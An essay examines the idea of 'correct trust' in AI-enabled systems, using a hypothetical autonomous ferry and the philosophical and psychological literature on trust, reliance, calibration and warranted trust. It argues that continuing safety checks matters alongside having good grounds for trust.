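# Correct trust and blind trust in AI-enabled systems

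## What does it mean to trust an AI-enabled system correctly?

Trust in a person, an organisation or a technical system is correct when it rests on good grounds and people continue to use the rules, checks and standards that keep the system safe. Blind trust lacks such grounds, or people use it as a reason to stop checking. The idea goes back to the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo's four-page essay *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017). Jon Arne Glomsrud and Tita Alissa Bach turned it into a definition in *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023). Glomsrud and Bach work at DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships, energy installations and, more recently, systems that use artificial intelligence.

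### The vocabulary

An AI-enabled system is "any system that contains or relies on one or more AI components". *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023) took this definition from a recommended practice that DNV was then drafting. A component here is a unit of software with its own function, built from models, data and algorithms. On a ferry without a captain, the program that detects kayaks in camera images is a component, and the AI-enabled system is the whole ferry, including its motors, emergency plan and the operator watching from shore. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) also counts human operators and safety mechanisms as part of the system. This broad definition matters because a passenger trusts the whole system, and much of what can go wrong lies outside the software.

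Glomsrud and Bach use a definition of trust by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. The party that trusts is the trustor, and whoever or whatever it trusts is the trustee. Trust is the trustor's willingness to be vulnerable to what the trustee does, in the expectation that the trustee will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control it. Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 empirical studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* and found that only seven defined trust, four of them using Mayer's definition.

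People overtrust a system when they trust it more than its trustworthiness supports, and undertrust it when they trust it less than that. Assurance is meant to prevent both. Glomsrud and Bach describe it as grounds for justified confidence that have been systematically gathered, analysed and communicated. Hafver's slide presentation for DNV, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (2025), quotes the international standard ISO 15026-1, which ties those grounds to a particular claim, such as that a system is safe or secure. Assurance mechanisms are the rules, standards, norms and checks that produce the grounds or keep them current.

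*Trust vs. Confidence* (Adams, 2005), a short theoretical paper for Canada's defence research agency, distinguishes two terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Confidence, in Adams's sense, is a judgement about one specific thing, such as whether a colleague will turn up on time. People form it from past frequencies, and they can form it with nothing at stake. Trust is broader. It draws on emotions and motives as well as facts, often includes a view of what the other party intends, and only arises where the trustor could lose something. Glomsrud and Bach apply this distinction to the ferry. A passenger is confident if she expects it to be on time today because it was on time yesterday, but she trusts it when she steps aboard knowing that she could drown.

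They go on to call confidence the most important ingredient of correct trust, and they hold that people can extrapolate from confidence to trust. Adams is more guarded about that step. She writes that many separate confidence judgements will influence how trustworthy somebody seems, but that they do not add up to trust, because the trustor still has to take a "leap of faith" beyond the evidence. If she is right, even excellent assurance is not enough for trust. It can establish that a vehicle's brakes work and that its sensors work in fog, but the trustor must still judge whether to board, and correct trust can at most reduce how far that judgement goes beyond the evidence.

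### "Trust and forget"

Taddeo treats trust as delegation without supervision, and she sees its purpose as saving effort. In her example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop down the road is closed today. Bob trusts her, so he doesn't walk over to check or ask how she knows. A society in which nobody trusted doctors, teachers or drivers would spend much of its time checking on them. Too much trust is also harmful, because it leads to a loss of control and coordination.

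By 2017, she argued, people had begun to extend this sort of trust to digital technologies for weighty tasks such as choosing whom to hire, advising on parole, diagnosing disease, and minding toddlers and the elderly. Nobody could supervise every run of every algorithm, so some trust was unavoidable. But the technology blends into its surroundings until people stop noticing it, and they remember it only when something goes badly wrong. She called this the "trust and forget" dynamic and feared that it would erode human control. In her essay, correct trust is the kind that avoids this dynamic, though she does not define it much more closely.

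Her example is COMPAS, Northpointe's program for estimating how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. It bases its scores on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from records. The news organisation ProPublica reported that scores of this kind had become common in American courtrooms and informed decisions from the setting of bonds onwards. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its journalists Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the predictions for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the following two years. Taddeo quotes their best-known result, that the program had wrongly put 45 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend in that time in a higher-risk class, compared with 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend.

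She reads this as implicit bias and as a breach of the right to a fair trial. The case is more complicated than her essay suggests. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the program was wrong about equally often for both groups, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. But it more often mislabelled black defendants as dangerous and white defendants as safe. A court official who compared only overall error rates would have found nothing wrong. ProPublica also reported that Northpointe kept its exact calculations secret, so few people could have looked further. "Forget" is therefore not quite the right verb for the defendants, who had never been in a position to check.

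This rather strengthens Taddeo's conclusion. She first considers better design, such as a pop-up message warning users that an algorithm picked their search results based on their profile. She grants that such devices help, but each suits one technology in one setting. What counts as correct trust also depends on the society people want to live in, such as an open and tolerant one, and interface designers cannot settle that. She therefore asks for norms on transparency about how organisations use these technologies, on meaningful human oversight, and on the liability of designers, providers and users. Transparency would have been the most directly relevant to COMPAS. Oversight looks less dependable, since *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites research in which human overseers performed unreliably because they lacked competence or had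 bad incentives.

Taddeo became warier of the word "trust". In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) wanted cybersecurity standards to aim for reliable, constantly monitored systems instead of trust. The Next Web (2020) reported Taddeo's view that "trustworthy AI" is a misnomer.

### From a warning to a definition

Glomsrud and Bach kept the word "correctly" and defined it in a way people can act on. They write that trusting correctly means that people who already trust someone or something still follow the assurance mechanisms carefully, whether these are formal rules and standards or simply good practice. Under this DNV definition, everyone who deals with a system should follow the norms already in force, whereas Taddeo had asked for new ones.

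Correct trust requires both having grounds and continuing to follow the mechanisms, and a person can meet one requirement without the other. A ferry operator who knows the machinery thoroughly and has had five years of uneventful crossings has good grounds, but he trusts incorrectly if he therefore stops using the boarding checklist. A trainee who ticks every box on her first morning without any idea whether the ferry is sound follows the mechanisms but has no grounds, so she doesn't meet the definition either.

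An operator can both have grounds for trust and follow the mechanisms that support it. A passenger can do little to follow mechanisms herself. She can listen to the safety announcement, stay behind the markings on the deck, and perhaps call the shore if something looks odd. Other people are responsible for the checklist, the sensor maintenance and the software tests. Trusting correctly therefore depends almost entirely on her having grounds, most importantly for believing that those people are following their mechanisms.

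Two years later, Glomsrud and Bach (2025) presented a shortened version, also titled *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, at a European conference on safety and risk. The definition is almost word for word the same, but the term changes from "correct trust" to the "correct level of trust". The new term fits less well because a level is an amount, and the veteran operator who skips his checklist may trust the ferry exactly as much as it deserves but still act wrongly. Glomsrud and Bach seem to recognize this problem, because they add that trusting at a correct level is much more than avoiding too much or too little trust. The conference version omits the three characters used to make the argument in 2023.

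### Alice, Bob, Carol and the ferry

The ferry in Glomsrud and Bach's story is partly based on a real project in Trondheim, Norway. A professor there opposed a new footbridge because it would have blocked the canal for vintage boats, and residents were also unhappy when the municipality planned another bridge. These objections led to the idea of a self-steering electric ferry. A university research programme, a start-up called Zeabuz and a project with regulators and DNV followed, and a second ferry went into testing in Stockholm. Neither ferry was fully autonomous by 2025, but Glomsrud and Bach imagine a finished version with nobody in charge on board.

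A hypothetical AI-enabled ferry serves a peninsula whose residents otherwise have to drive around the water to reach the city centre. In one scenario, the developers involve residents and regulators from the beginning. The ferry halves the commute, housing and offices are built on the far shore, and road traffic falls. In the other, a few technical people at a university build the ferry alone and involve everyone else late. Hardly anyone rides, the investors leave, and the service closes.

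In the successful version, Alice and Bob live on the peninsula but are sceptical of new technology and slow to try the ferry. Alice's family and close friends talk her into a trip. She tells Bob afterwards that she did not feel safe. No one was at the controls, the safety information from the loudspeakers and posters was unfamiliar, and she grew anxious whenever waves or another ferry came near. Bob had been planning to use the ferry, which would cut his journey to work by more than half, but he now decides against it. Glomsrud and Bach insist that this is not blind trust in Alice, because a long friendship has taught Bob how good her judgement is and that she means well by him.

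The same week, Bob meets Carol, a new colleague who has also taken the ferry and found it very safe, even enjoyable. Bob has no history with her, so he does not take her word for it and presses her for reasons. She tells him that she helped develop the ferry in her previous job, and explains its safety mechanisms in detail, with evidence and reasoning. His mistrust subsides enough for him to try the ferry.

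On board he sees a safety certificate, and brochures and posters about operational safety. Emergency plans and equipment are in place. When the waves grow, a remote operator tells the passengers that this is normal, that the ride will soon be calmer and that the operators have full control. The ride does become calmer. Bob arrives safely, and the authors conclude that he trusted the ferry correctly and that his confidence was justified. He can now use what he has learned to win over Alice.

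A single sentence outside this story describes the failure they warn against. In it, an operator who relies too much on the ferry's technology skips a safety checklist at boarding.

### How good are Bob's grounds?

Bob does better than someone who boards without thinking. He notices that two witnesses disagree, asks questions and changes his mind for reasons, but the reasons he ends up with are weak.

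His trust in Alice is an odd starting point. He knows from their friendship that she is honest and has his interests at heart, but not whether she can judge a ferry's safety. She reports only anxiety, not a fault or near miss. The ferry in the story is safe, and although good grounds can lead to a false belief, the standard for good grounds is low if a friend's unease is enough.

Carol knows far more, but she is a former developer speaking about her own work, and people seldom describe their own work as dangerous. Glomsrud and Bach count her past only in her favour, as expertise, although it also bears on her impartiality. Her inside knowledge dates from a job she has left, and the software may have changed since. Bob hears no second expert, and nothing in the story suggests that he could tell a sound technical explanation from one that is merely fluent.

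Bob can see the certificate on the wall, but he cannot find out what the inspectors tested or whether the ferry still matches the one they examined. In October 2023, DNV announced new guidance for industrial AI and warned that its conventional certificates, normally valid for three to five years, could lose their validity with every data point an AI-enabled system collects (DNV, 2023). Bob's certificate records a one-time assessment, a kind of assessment that DNV's later position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, rejects on similar grounds.

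The safe arrival is the weakest evidence that Bob was right to trust the ferry, although the example presents it as vindicating him. Suppose the ferry had a serious accident once in every 10,000 crossings. At 100 crossings a day, that would mean a serious accident about every three months, yet Bob would still arrive unharmed 9,999 times out of 10,000. One good trip therefore tells him almost nothing about whether the ferry is safe. Ruling out such an accident rate with 95 percent confidence from experience alone would take about 30,000 consecutive crossings without an accident, if each crossing carries the same independent risk. The operator's remark about the waves came true, which is reassuring about the operator's knowledge of the water but has no bearing on whether the ferry would spot a swimmer at dusk.

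Glomsrud and Bach could reply that the characters are placeholders to aid comprehension, as they state explicitly. They could add that Carol only gets Bob to try the ferry, that he keeps watching once he is aboard, and that a trial ride needs less proof than a daily commute. They could also point out that ordinary passengers do not audit ships. People board aircraft and take medicines on the strength of inspections they did not see, and Bob likewise relies on Carol and the certificate, which rest on a long chain of other people's work.

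That last reply is a good one, but it leaves a problem. A second Bob could do everything the first did, with the same conversation, certificate and smooth crossing, but on a ferry whose operator has stopped using the checklist. The definition does not settle whether he too trusts correctly. If he does, correct trust offers him little protection, and if he does not, the difference lies with an operator he will never meet. A certificate that showed the software version and the date of the last check, and that lapsed when the system changed, would reduce this problem. Similarly, DNV's own 2023 guidance calls for assurance at least as often as the system changes.

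Both versions of the paper go further and call assurance the only proven and available way to foster correct trust, but they cite no study to support this claim. The authors declare no conflict of interest, but their employer sells assurance, so a reader may want more evidence that it is the only way.

### Is overtrust the worse mistake?

Glomsrud and Bach (2023) describe undertrust and overtrust as equally problematic, but a few lines later they call overtrust the bigger issue. They reason that undertrust is the predictable first reaction to anything unfamiliar, so developers expect it and work against it. The consequences of overtrust get less discussion, and overtrust can gradually develop once the ferry is part of the daily routine and people watch it less closely.

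This argument is about how much attention the two mistakes get, and it doesn't establish how much harm either one does. A neglected problem can be a small one. The premise of neglect is also less true than it was. By July 2026, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) was warning general readers that people lose the competence to oversee an AI system when it takes over the work that kept them in practice.

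A better argument is that overtrust is harder to notice, and the conference version comes close to it when it calls overtrust "more deceptive". When passengers undertrust a ferry, it sails half empty and its owners know within weeks. When an operator overtrusts it and skips a checklist, there is usually no consequence, so each skip makes the next seem safe, and the first clear sign of trouble may be an accident. Overtrust can also do more harm, at least on the water, where it can kill people, while undertrust deprives commuters of a shorter trip and loses investors some money. This does not hold for every system. A hospital that refuses a sound diagnostic tool also harms patients, and those patients are hard to count. Overtrust is plausibly the worse mistake where failures are rare and grave and people can manage without the system.

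DNV's own publicity, by contrast, mostly treats too little trust as the problem. Its page on the recommended practice, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, presents negative user perception as the difficulty and acceptance as the goal. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* (2026) attributes the failure of 95 percent of industrial AI pilots to companies being unable to trust them to scale safely. The ferry story has the same slant, since no one in it learns to trust the ferry less. Alice and Bob both start with too little trust, and in the happy ending Bob rides the ferry and starts trying to persuade Alice.

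## How does correct trust differ from reliance and from calibrated trust?

Bob trusts his friend Alice, and eventually he also trusts the ferry. Glomsrud and Bach use the word "trust" for both, but many philosophers would use it only for Alice, because they think people trust each other and merely rely on machines. Psychologists who study automation distinguish trust from reliance in a different way, and AI researchers call trust that fits its object "calibrated" or "warranted". Correct trust overlaps with each of these ideas but is not the same as any of them.

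### Betrayal and disappointment

People rely on something when they act on the assumption that it will behave as they expect, according to the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* (2021). They rely on buses to keep to the timetable and on chairs to hold them up. They may be annoyed when these things fail, but they can't sensibly accuse a chair of betrayal.

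*Trust and Antitrust* (Annette Baier, 1986) builds its account of trust on this difference, proposing that trust is reliance on another person's good will. Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they depended on his habits and not on his attitude towards them. She also writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." After someone deliberately poisons food on a local shop's shelves, for example, customers may have no choice but to go on buying there. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they can rely on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards.

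As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as accepting that another person could harm the truster through ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to. Mayer's definition, which Glomsrud and Bach use, also centres on vulnerability but does not mention good will. Baier's standard for reasonable trust, by contrast, requires good grounds for confidence in the other person's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting the opposite. That weaker condition makes sense among strangers in a library, but it would be a poor standard for an untested ferry, since a passenger who has no reason to suspect a fault may not have looked for one.

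Good will is not enough for trustworthiness either, as Baier recognised. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it, because the parents entrusted him only with the care of their child. An operator who drops a safety check to get tired commuters home sooner makes the same mistake.

Katherine Hawley distinguished trust from reliance by commitment rather than good will. In her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* includes her example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is bad at judging quantities, and a colleague who comes to count on the leftovers. The colleague relies on him but does not trust him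 to provide lunch, since he never committed himself to it. Metapsychology's review of her later book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, adds that an unreliable person is therefore not automatically untrustworthy.

Hawley also contrasted a friend with a shelf, in a passage quoted in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024). If a friend who promised to look after a precious vase carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If the vase breaks because a shelf collapses, the owner may be just as upset, but it makes no sense to want an apology from the shelf.

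Commitment explains trust in a ferry service better than good will does. Passengers don't know whether the operator on shore cares about them. Zac Cogley ties the feeling of betrayal to the rupture of an important relationship, and finds the clearest cases of trust among friends, partners and parents, whose relationships are very different from a passenger's with a ferry company. But a ferry company makes commitments in its timetable and safety procedures, and passengers can resent it for breaking them.

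### Can anyone trust a machine?

In 2019, the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI said that both AI technology and the organisations behind it should be trustworthy. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objected that trust in the technology is impossible. He sorts philosophers' accounts of trust into three kinds. On the rational account, the trustor weighs the probabilities and predicts that the trustee will do what it is trusted to do. On the affective account, which includes Baier's, the trustor also counts on the trustee's good will. On the normative account, the trustor expects the trustee to do what it ought to do.

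All three accounts require confidence, a belief that the trustee is competent, and vulnerability, and a passenger can have all of these towards a ferry. The affective and normative accounts also require that the trustee could betray her, and that it acts from good will or obligation. Ferry software has neither motive, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Only the rational account can apply to it, and Ryan argues that this account describes reliance, not trust, because it does not depend on why the trustee acts. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about hospitals, where patients may have to rely on AI systems that cannot be trustworthy in this sense.

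Part of Ryan's argument depends on how he uses the word "trust". Someone who accepts Mayer's definition, which does not mention motives, can agree with every fact Ryan cites about software and still call the passenger's attitude trust. People also talk and behave as if they trust objects. In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, Tallant disagrees with most philosophers and argues that people really do trust a ladder to hold them, although they should not. Other philosophers define trust as an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can take towards a rope as easily as towards a friend.

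Ryan's practical worry applies whatever words we use. If passengers come to think that the ferry itself broke their trust, they may stop asking who built it and who was on duty. This is also a reason to doubt a common argument for speaking of trust in AI. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "trust" to "reliance" because people treat AI models as if they had intentions, even though the models are tools. This widespread mistake is a weak basis for a definition, and Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, warn that it lets developers deny responsibility for what they have made.

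They relay a better reply to Ryan, which they call the "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, makes a similar division using a model from management research, in which trust depends on competence (skills, reliability, experience) and integrity (motives, honesty, character). She suggests that the system has to be competent, while integrity may only matter in the engineers, designers and companies behind it. These people and companies can show their integrity by reporting honestly to regulators how the system works.

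On this view, much of the dispute disappears for an AI-enabled system in the broad sense, because the system includes people. Bob can only rely on the program that spots kayaks, but he can trust the operator on shore to watch over it and the company to repair it. If the program misses a kayak despite everyone's care, the ferry has failed but nobody has betrayed Bob, whereas the operator has betrayed him if the program missed it because the operator had stopped doing the checks. Correct trust depends on these people, because no program can commit to following a rule.

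The reply is harder to apply when the supplier is a large company. Hawley recommended giving up the idea of trust in groups, and if she was right, "the supplier" must refer to particular people, most of whom a passenger cannot name. Donati objects that both sides of the debate ignore the moral side of people's dealings with machines. She points out that a faulty thermostat leaves a room cold but a faulty autonomous vehicle can kill, so "mere reliance" seems an inadequate description. But the stakes cannot explain the difference, because a climbing rope can also kill and is still something people rely on. The vehicle differs from the rope in that many people keep making decisions about it after it is sold.

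### Attitude and behaviour

Psychologists are more interested in whether people's feelings about a ferry predict what they do than in whether "trust" is the right word for those feelings. John Lee and Katrina See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance, in this research, is behaviour, so an operator relies on the autopilot when she leaves the steering to it, whatever she thinks of it.

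Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. Devitt's example of reliance without trust is people who accept a privacy policy they know allows a company to share their data, because the service is too useful to give up. Duenser and Douglas point to employees who have to use a tool at work although they distrust its maker. Trust without reliance is even more common. A resident may think the ferry is perfectly safe but never board it because she lives on the city side.

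Philosophers would describe some of these cases differently. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something includes relying on her to do it, so the resident who never boards does not trust the crew with anything. On Lee and See's account, she can trust the ferry without having any occasion to rely on it. Neither usage is wrong, but "people trust the ferry" can mean two different things, and a company that infers trust from ticket sales has measured only behaviour. If the ferry is the only quick way to work, people may fill it even though they are afraid of it.

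Users' trust can become better calibrated without much change in their reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users of an expert system information about how it worked. The users' confidence moved closer to the system's real reliability, but they were hardly more willing to take its advice. This is a problem for any attempt to make people act safely by informing them.

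### Right on average, wrong in fog

Engineers began to worry about people trusting machines too much or too little when computers started giving advice. Muir proposed a model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids in 1987, and in the 1990s Lee and Moray described calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Lee and See linked overtrust to misuse, such as running a system where it isn't safe, and too little trust to disuse, such as leaving a sound system switched off.

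The correspondence sounds simple, but it can hold on average while failing on every single trip. Suppose a ferry program reads the water correctly on 90 percent of trips in clear weather and on 60 percent of trips in fog. (No authority would license such a ferry; the numbers are for easy arithmetic.) Five trips in six are clear. Its overall success rate is then

5/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 60% = 75% + 10% = 85%.

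A user who expects 85 percent on every trip is calibrated on average. She undertrusts the program by 5 points in clear weather and overtrusts it by 25 points in fog, but the errors cancel out because there are five clear trips for each foggy one.

Her overtrust in fog and undertrust in clear weather don't cancel out in practice. In 60 trips, the program makes five mistakes on the 50 clear ones and four on the 10 foggy ones, so nearly half the mistakes fall in the sixth of trips where she trusts it too much. If she had time to double-check ten trips, she could catch four mistakes by choosing the foggy ones, but only one by choosing clear ones. Trusting the program 85 percent on every trip gives her no reason to prefer the foggy ones. The 85 percent average also depends on how often it is foggy. In a month when half the trips are foggy, the program is right only 75 percent of the time, so she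 overtrusts it overall as well.

She lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A colleague who expects 90 percent in clear weather and 60 percent in fog has the same average but far better resolution. A person can also have resolution without calibration. Someone who expects 100 and 70 percent is exactly right about the difference between the two kinds of weather but overtrusts the program by 10 points in both.

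Jacovi and colleagues extend this point to a yes-or-no model that is right only half the time. If its mistakes are random, it is no more useful than a coin toss. But suppose it assesses loan applicants, and correctly classifies 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of a second group of equal size. Although its accuracy is still 50 percent, a loan officer who knows the pattern can follow its predictions for the first group, reverse them for the second, and be right 90 percent of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its general performance than on knowing when it is right and when it is wrong.

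Even with perfect resolution, calibration covers only part of what matters. An expected success rate is strictly what Adams calls confidence, a prediction that somebody could make with nothing at stake. It doesn't settle whether 90 percent is good enough, which depends on whether the program recommends restaurants or looks out for swimmers. Whether trust matches a system's performance also depends on what researchers measure. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the field concentrates on technical properties such as robustness and neglects the people and institutions around a system. An operator whose trust matched the camera program's accuracy exactly might not know that the life jackets were missing.

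### Where the trust comes from

Calibration compares how much someone trusts a system with how trustworthy it is, and ignores how she came to trust it. Jacovi and colleagues add a causal condition, under which trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They imagine a user who trusts a program because its interface looks good. Her trust may often turn out well, because well-funded teams tend to produce both good-looking interfaces and accurate models. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, she would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

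The definition suggests a test, which they set out in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it or by swapping in one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more users' trust changes when the system becomes more or less trustworthy, the more of that trust was warranted. A ferry company could test this in a simulator by degrading the camera program without telling the operators and watching whether they become warier. Technical training does not guarantee that they would. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists were prone to unwarranted trust.

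Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. It is intrinsic when a user understands how the model reaches its decisions and finds that this matches her own idea of sound reasoning. It is extrinsic when it comes from the model's behaviour, such as its record in use, its test results or an expert's opinion. Extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, so the evaluation has to resemble the conditions users will later face. For example, faultless trials in clear summer weather are poor evidence of how a system will perform in autumn fog.

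These definitions always apply to a particular "contract", a term Jacovi and colleagues took from Tallant, who had built on Hawley's idea of commitment. To trust a model contractually is to believe that it will keep to a specific behaviour, such as being accurate, protecting privacy or not discriminating by race. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who is positive that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones. Whether Hoffman trusts his software therefore depends on which behaviour is meant. The contract also includes the context, so trusting a ferry to read the water correctly is different from trusting it to do so in fog.

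In Hawley's account, however, commitments belong to people who can take them on and break them, whereas Jacovi and colleagues require only that a model be capable of the behaviour. They say that the word "contract" implies an obligation, which they place with the developer. But they leave trust in the developer out of their formal definition, because they regard it as trust between people, for which "warranted" in their causal sense is not well defined. They also leave out the question of which experts to believe. Bob's trust in the ferry depended almost entirely on Carol, the certificate and the voice from the shore, so the theory leaves out most of the risk a passenger faces.

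Warranted trust and calibrated trust can each occur without the other, although Jacovi and colleagues treat them as equivalent, and Duenser and Douglas follow them. The user who expects 85 percent could have taken the figure from a brochure for another ferry, in which case her trust would be calibrated on average only by accident. An operator might follow the monthly error logs closely but always add 10 points to his estimate out of optimism. His trust would pass the three-step test because it would rise and fall with the system's performance, but he would overtrust the ferry every month.

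### Four operators

None of these definitions covers whether a person does the checks. Four imaginary operators show how much difference this makes. Each supervises the ferry in the fog example from a desk on shore. The company requires them to read a visibility sensor on the water before every departure and, in fog, to slow the ferry and watch the camera images as well. They all have something at stake even though they are physically safe on shore, because each could lose a licence and would have to live with an accident.

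Ingrid has studied the error logs. She expects 90 percent accuracy in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, and would revise both figures if the logs changed. She reads the sensor every time.

Jonas learned the same figures from the same logs. He has stopped reading the sensor because he can see the water from his window.

Kari thinks that a ferry without a captain is a disgrace and that its program is no better than a coin toss, whatever the weather. She has never looked at the logs. She follows the rule exactly because that is her job.

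Lars also expects the system to be right 90 percent of the time, and 60 percent in fog. He guessed that anything with such a modern control panel must be right nine times in ten, and that fog makes everything a third worse. He reads the sensor as the rule requires but has never compared his guess with the results.

| Operator | Relies on the ferry | Calibrated trust | Warranted trust | Correct trust |
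|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid: grounds, follows the checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas: grounds, skips the checks | Yes | Yes, in what he expects of each kind of weather | Yes, while he keeps up with the logs | No |
| Kari: no trust, follows the checks | Yes | No, she undertrusts it | No, she has no trust to warrant | No |
| Lars: lucky guess, follows the checks | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four rely on the ferry, because they let it cross with passengers on board. Ingrid and Jonas have identical beliefs about the program, so a psychologist could not tell them apart with a questionnaire. But Jonas needs to know the weather to use his figures, and he can't see the middle of the channel from his window. When there is fog out there, he sends the ferry across at full speed expecting 90 percent and gets 60. He is calibrated about fog in general but overtrusts the ferry by 30 points on that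 trip.

Ingrid's checks also protect passengers from mistakes that she expects. Knowing that the program will be wrong on four foggy trips in ten doesn't prevent those mistakes, but slowing the ferry and adding a lookout might.

The difference between them would grow over time. Suppose a software update makes the program worse in rain. Ingrid might notice, because she is often at the cameras and reads the logs. If Jonas comes to treat the logs as he treats the sensor, his trust will stay the same, and it will no longer be warranted by the three-step test. Following the mechanisms is therefore partly a way to keep the grounds for trust that a person already has. It could also give Lars the grounds he lacks, since he sees the results every day and could compare them with his guess for a few months.

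Kari is the hardest case for Glomsrud and Bach. Her passengers are about as safe as Ingrid's, although she trusts nothing, so the checks must account for most of that safety. Her distrust still has drawbacks. She may cancel crossings in fine weather or dismiss a sound warning because she thinks the program is guessing, and Taddeo's point about effort applies to anyone who supervises a system as if it were always about to fail. But these drawbacks are mostly delays and wasted attention. If a company could give its operators only careful procedure or well-founded trust, it should choose procedure.

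Other researchers have partly shifted their focus from attitudes to conduct. In *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, misplaced trust is a mismatch between people's trusting actions and the system's trustworthiness, so a doctor's behaviour counts along with her opinion. Correct trust goes further because it ties the required behaviour to rules that others have set. Jonas may be right that his window is good enough on most days, but he still breaks a commitment his passengers depend on. In Hawley's terms, that makes him untrustworthy to them, however well he understands the machine.

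A critic could fairly say that this stretches the word "trust". Glomsrud and Bach describe warranted trust plus compliance, and a company that wants to know what went wrong with Jonas would do better to record the two separately. The account of "trust as anti-monitoring" that Ferrario and Loi (2022) draw on even implies that the two work against each other, because it connects trusting a system with not needing to monitor it. On that account, Jonas trusts the ferry more than Ingrid does, and she trusts it a little less each time she takes a reading from the sensor.

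## Can someone trust a system and still check it?

Glomsrud and Bach want people to trust a system and keep checking it, which is close to impossible if monitoring a system reduces trust in it. Taddeo describes trust as delegation without supervision, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes it as an attitude of not questioning. A person who keeps checking a system seems not to trust it under either description.

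### Why trust saves effort

Taddeo describes trust as a property of relations that people already have, such as buying, negotiating or passing on information. When Bob takes Alice's word that the shop is closed, the relation is communication, and because he trusts her, he doesn't have to walk there or question her. In Taddeo's formal definition, the trustor has a goal and chooses to reach it through a task that the trustee performs, because he considers the trustee trustworthy. The relation is then advantageous to him, and Taddeo calls this property trust.

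The definition does not mention supervision, but supervision matters because a trustor who had to watch every step would gain very little from delegating. Ingrid may therefore still count as trusting the system, since she does not steer the ferry or watch the cameras in clear weather. Her sensor reading takes only a minute or two, so she keeps most of what she gains by delegating. But Taddeo also writes that delegation without supervision "characterises the presence of trust", and on that stricter wording the sensor reading counts against saying that Ingrid trusts the system.

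In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen defines trust as an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground whenever she puts her weight on it, but she doesn't trust it, because she examines it before each step. On a pavement, she walks and thinks about other things. Trust in this sense combines a disposition to accept at once that the thing will work with a second disposition to turn away questions about the first. Both can be strong or weak, and both can survive an interruption, so one uneven paving stone doesn't end a person's trust in pavements. Someone who already trusts needs a stronger reason to reopen the question than would sway someone who is still making up her mind.

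Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their attention is limited. After another driver lost control and hit his car head-on, his opinion of other drivers didn't change and he relied on them just as much, but he could no longer stop thinking about them. In *How much should we trust technology?* (New Statesman, 2021), he writes that constant vigilance is mentally exhausting. An experienced climber can concentrate on the climb because she has stopped thinking about her rope. Beginners often can't stop worrying even though they know that modern ropes hardly ever break, so the climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them practise falling until it bores them.

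Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among several, so he can accept that Ingrid trusts the ferry company in some other sense while she checks the ferry. His example of climbers also suggests a problem with the puzzle. A climber who never worries about her rope can still let her partner check her knot before she climbs, and few people would say she distrusts the rope.

### Leaving the checks to an institution

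One way to combine trust and checking is to leave the checking to people other than the person who trusts. Taddeo's norms do this because they govern the practice as a whole, so nobody has to supervise every run of an algorithm. Nguyen also allows for both, with the example of Esi, an imaginary memory researcher who can question her memory in general and still trust it in each particular case. She studies how memory fails and suspects her own, but she acts without question on what she remembers about breakfast or her next doctor's appointment.

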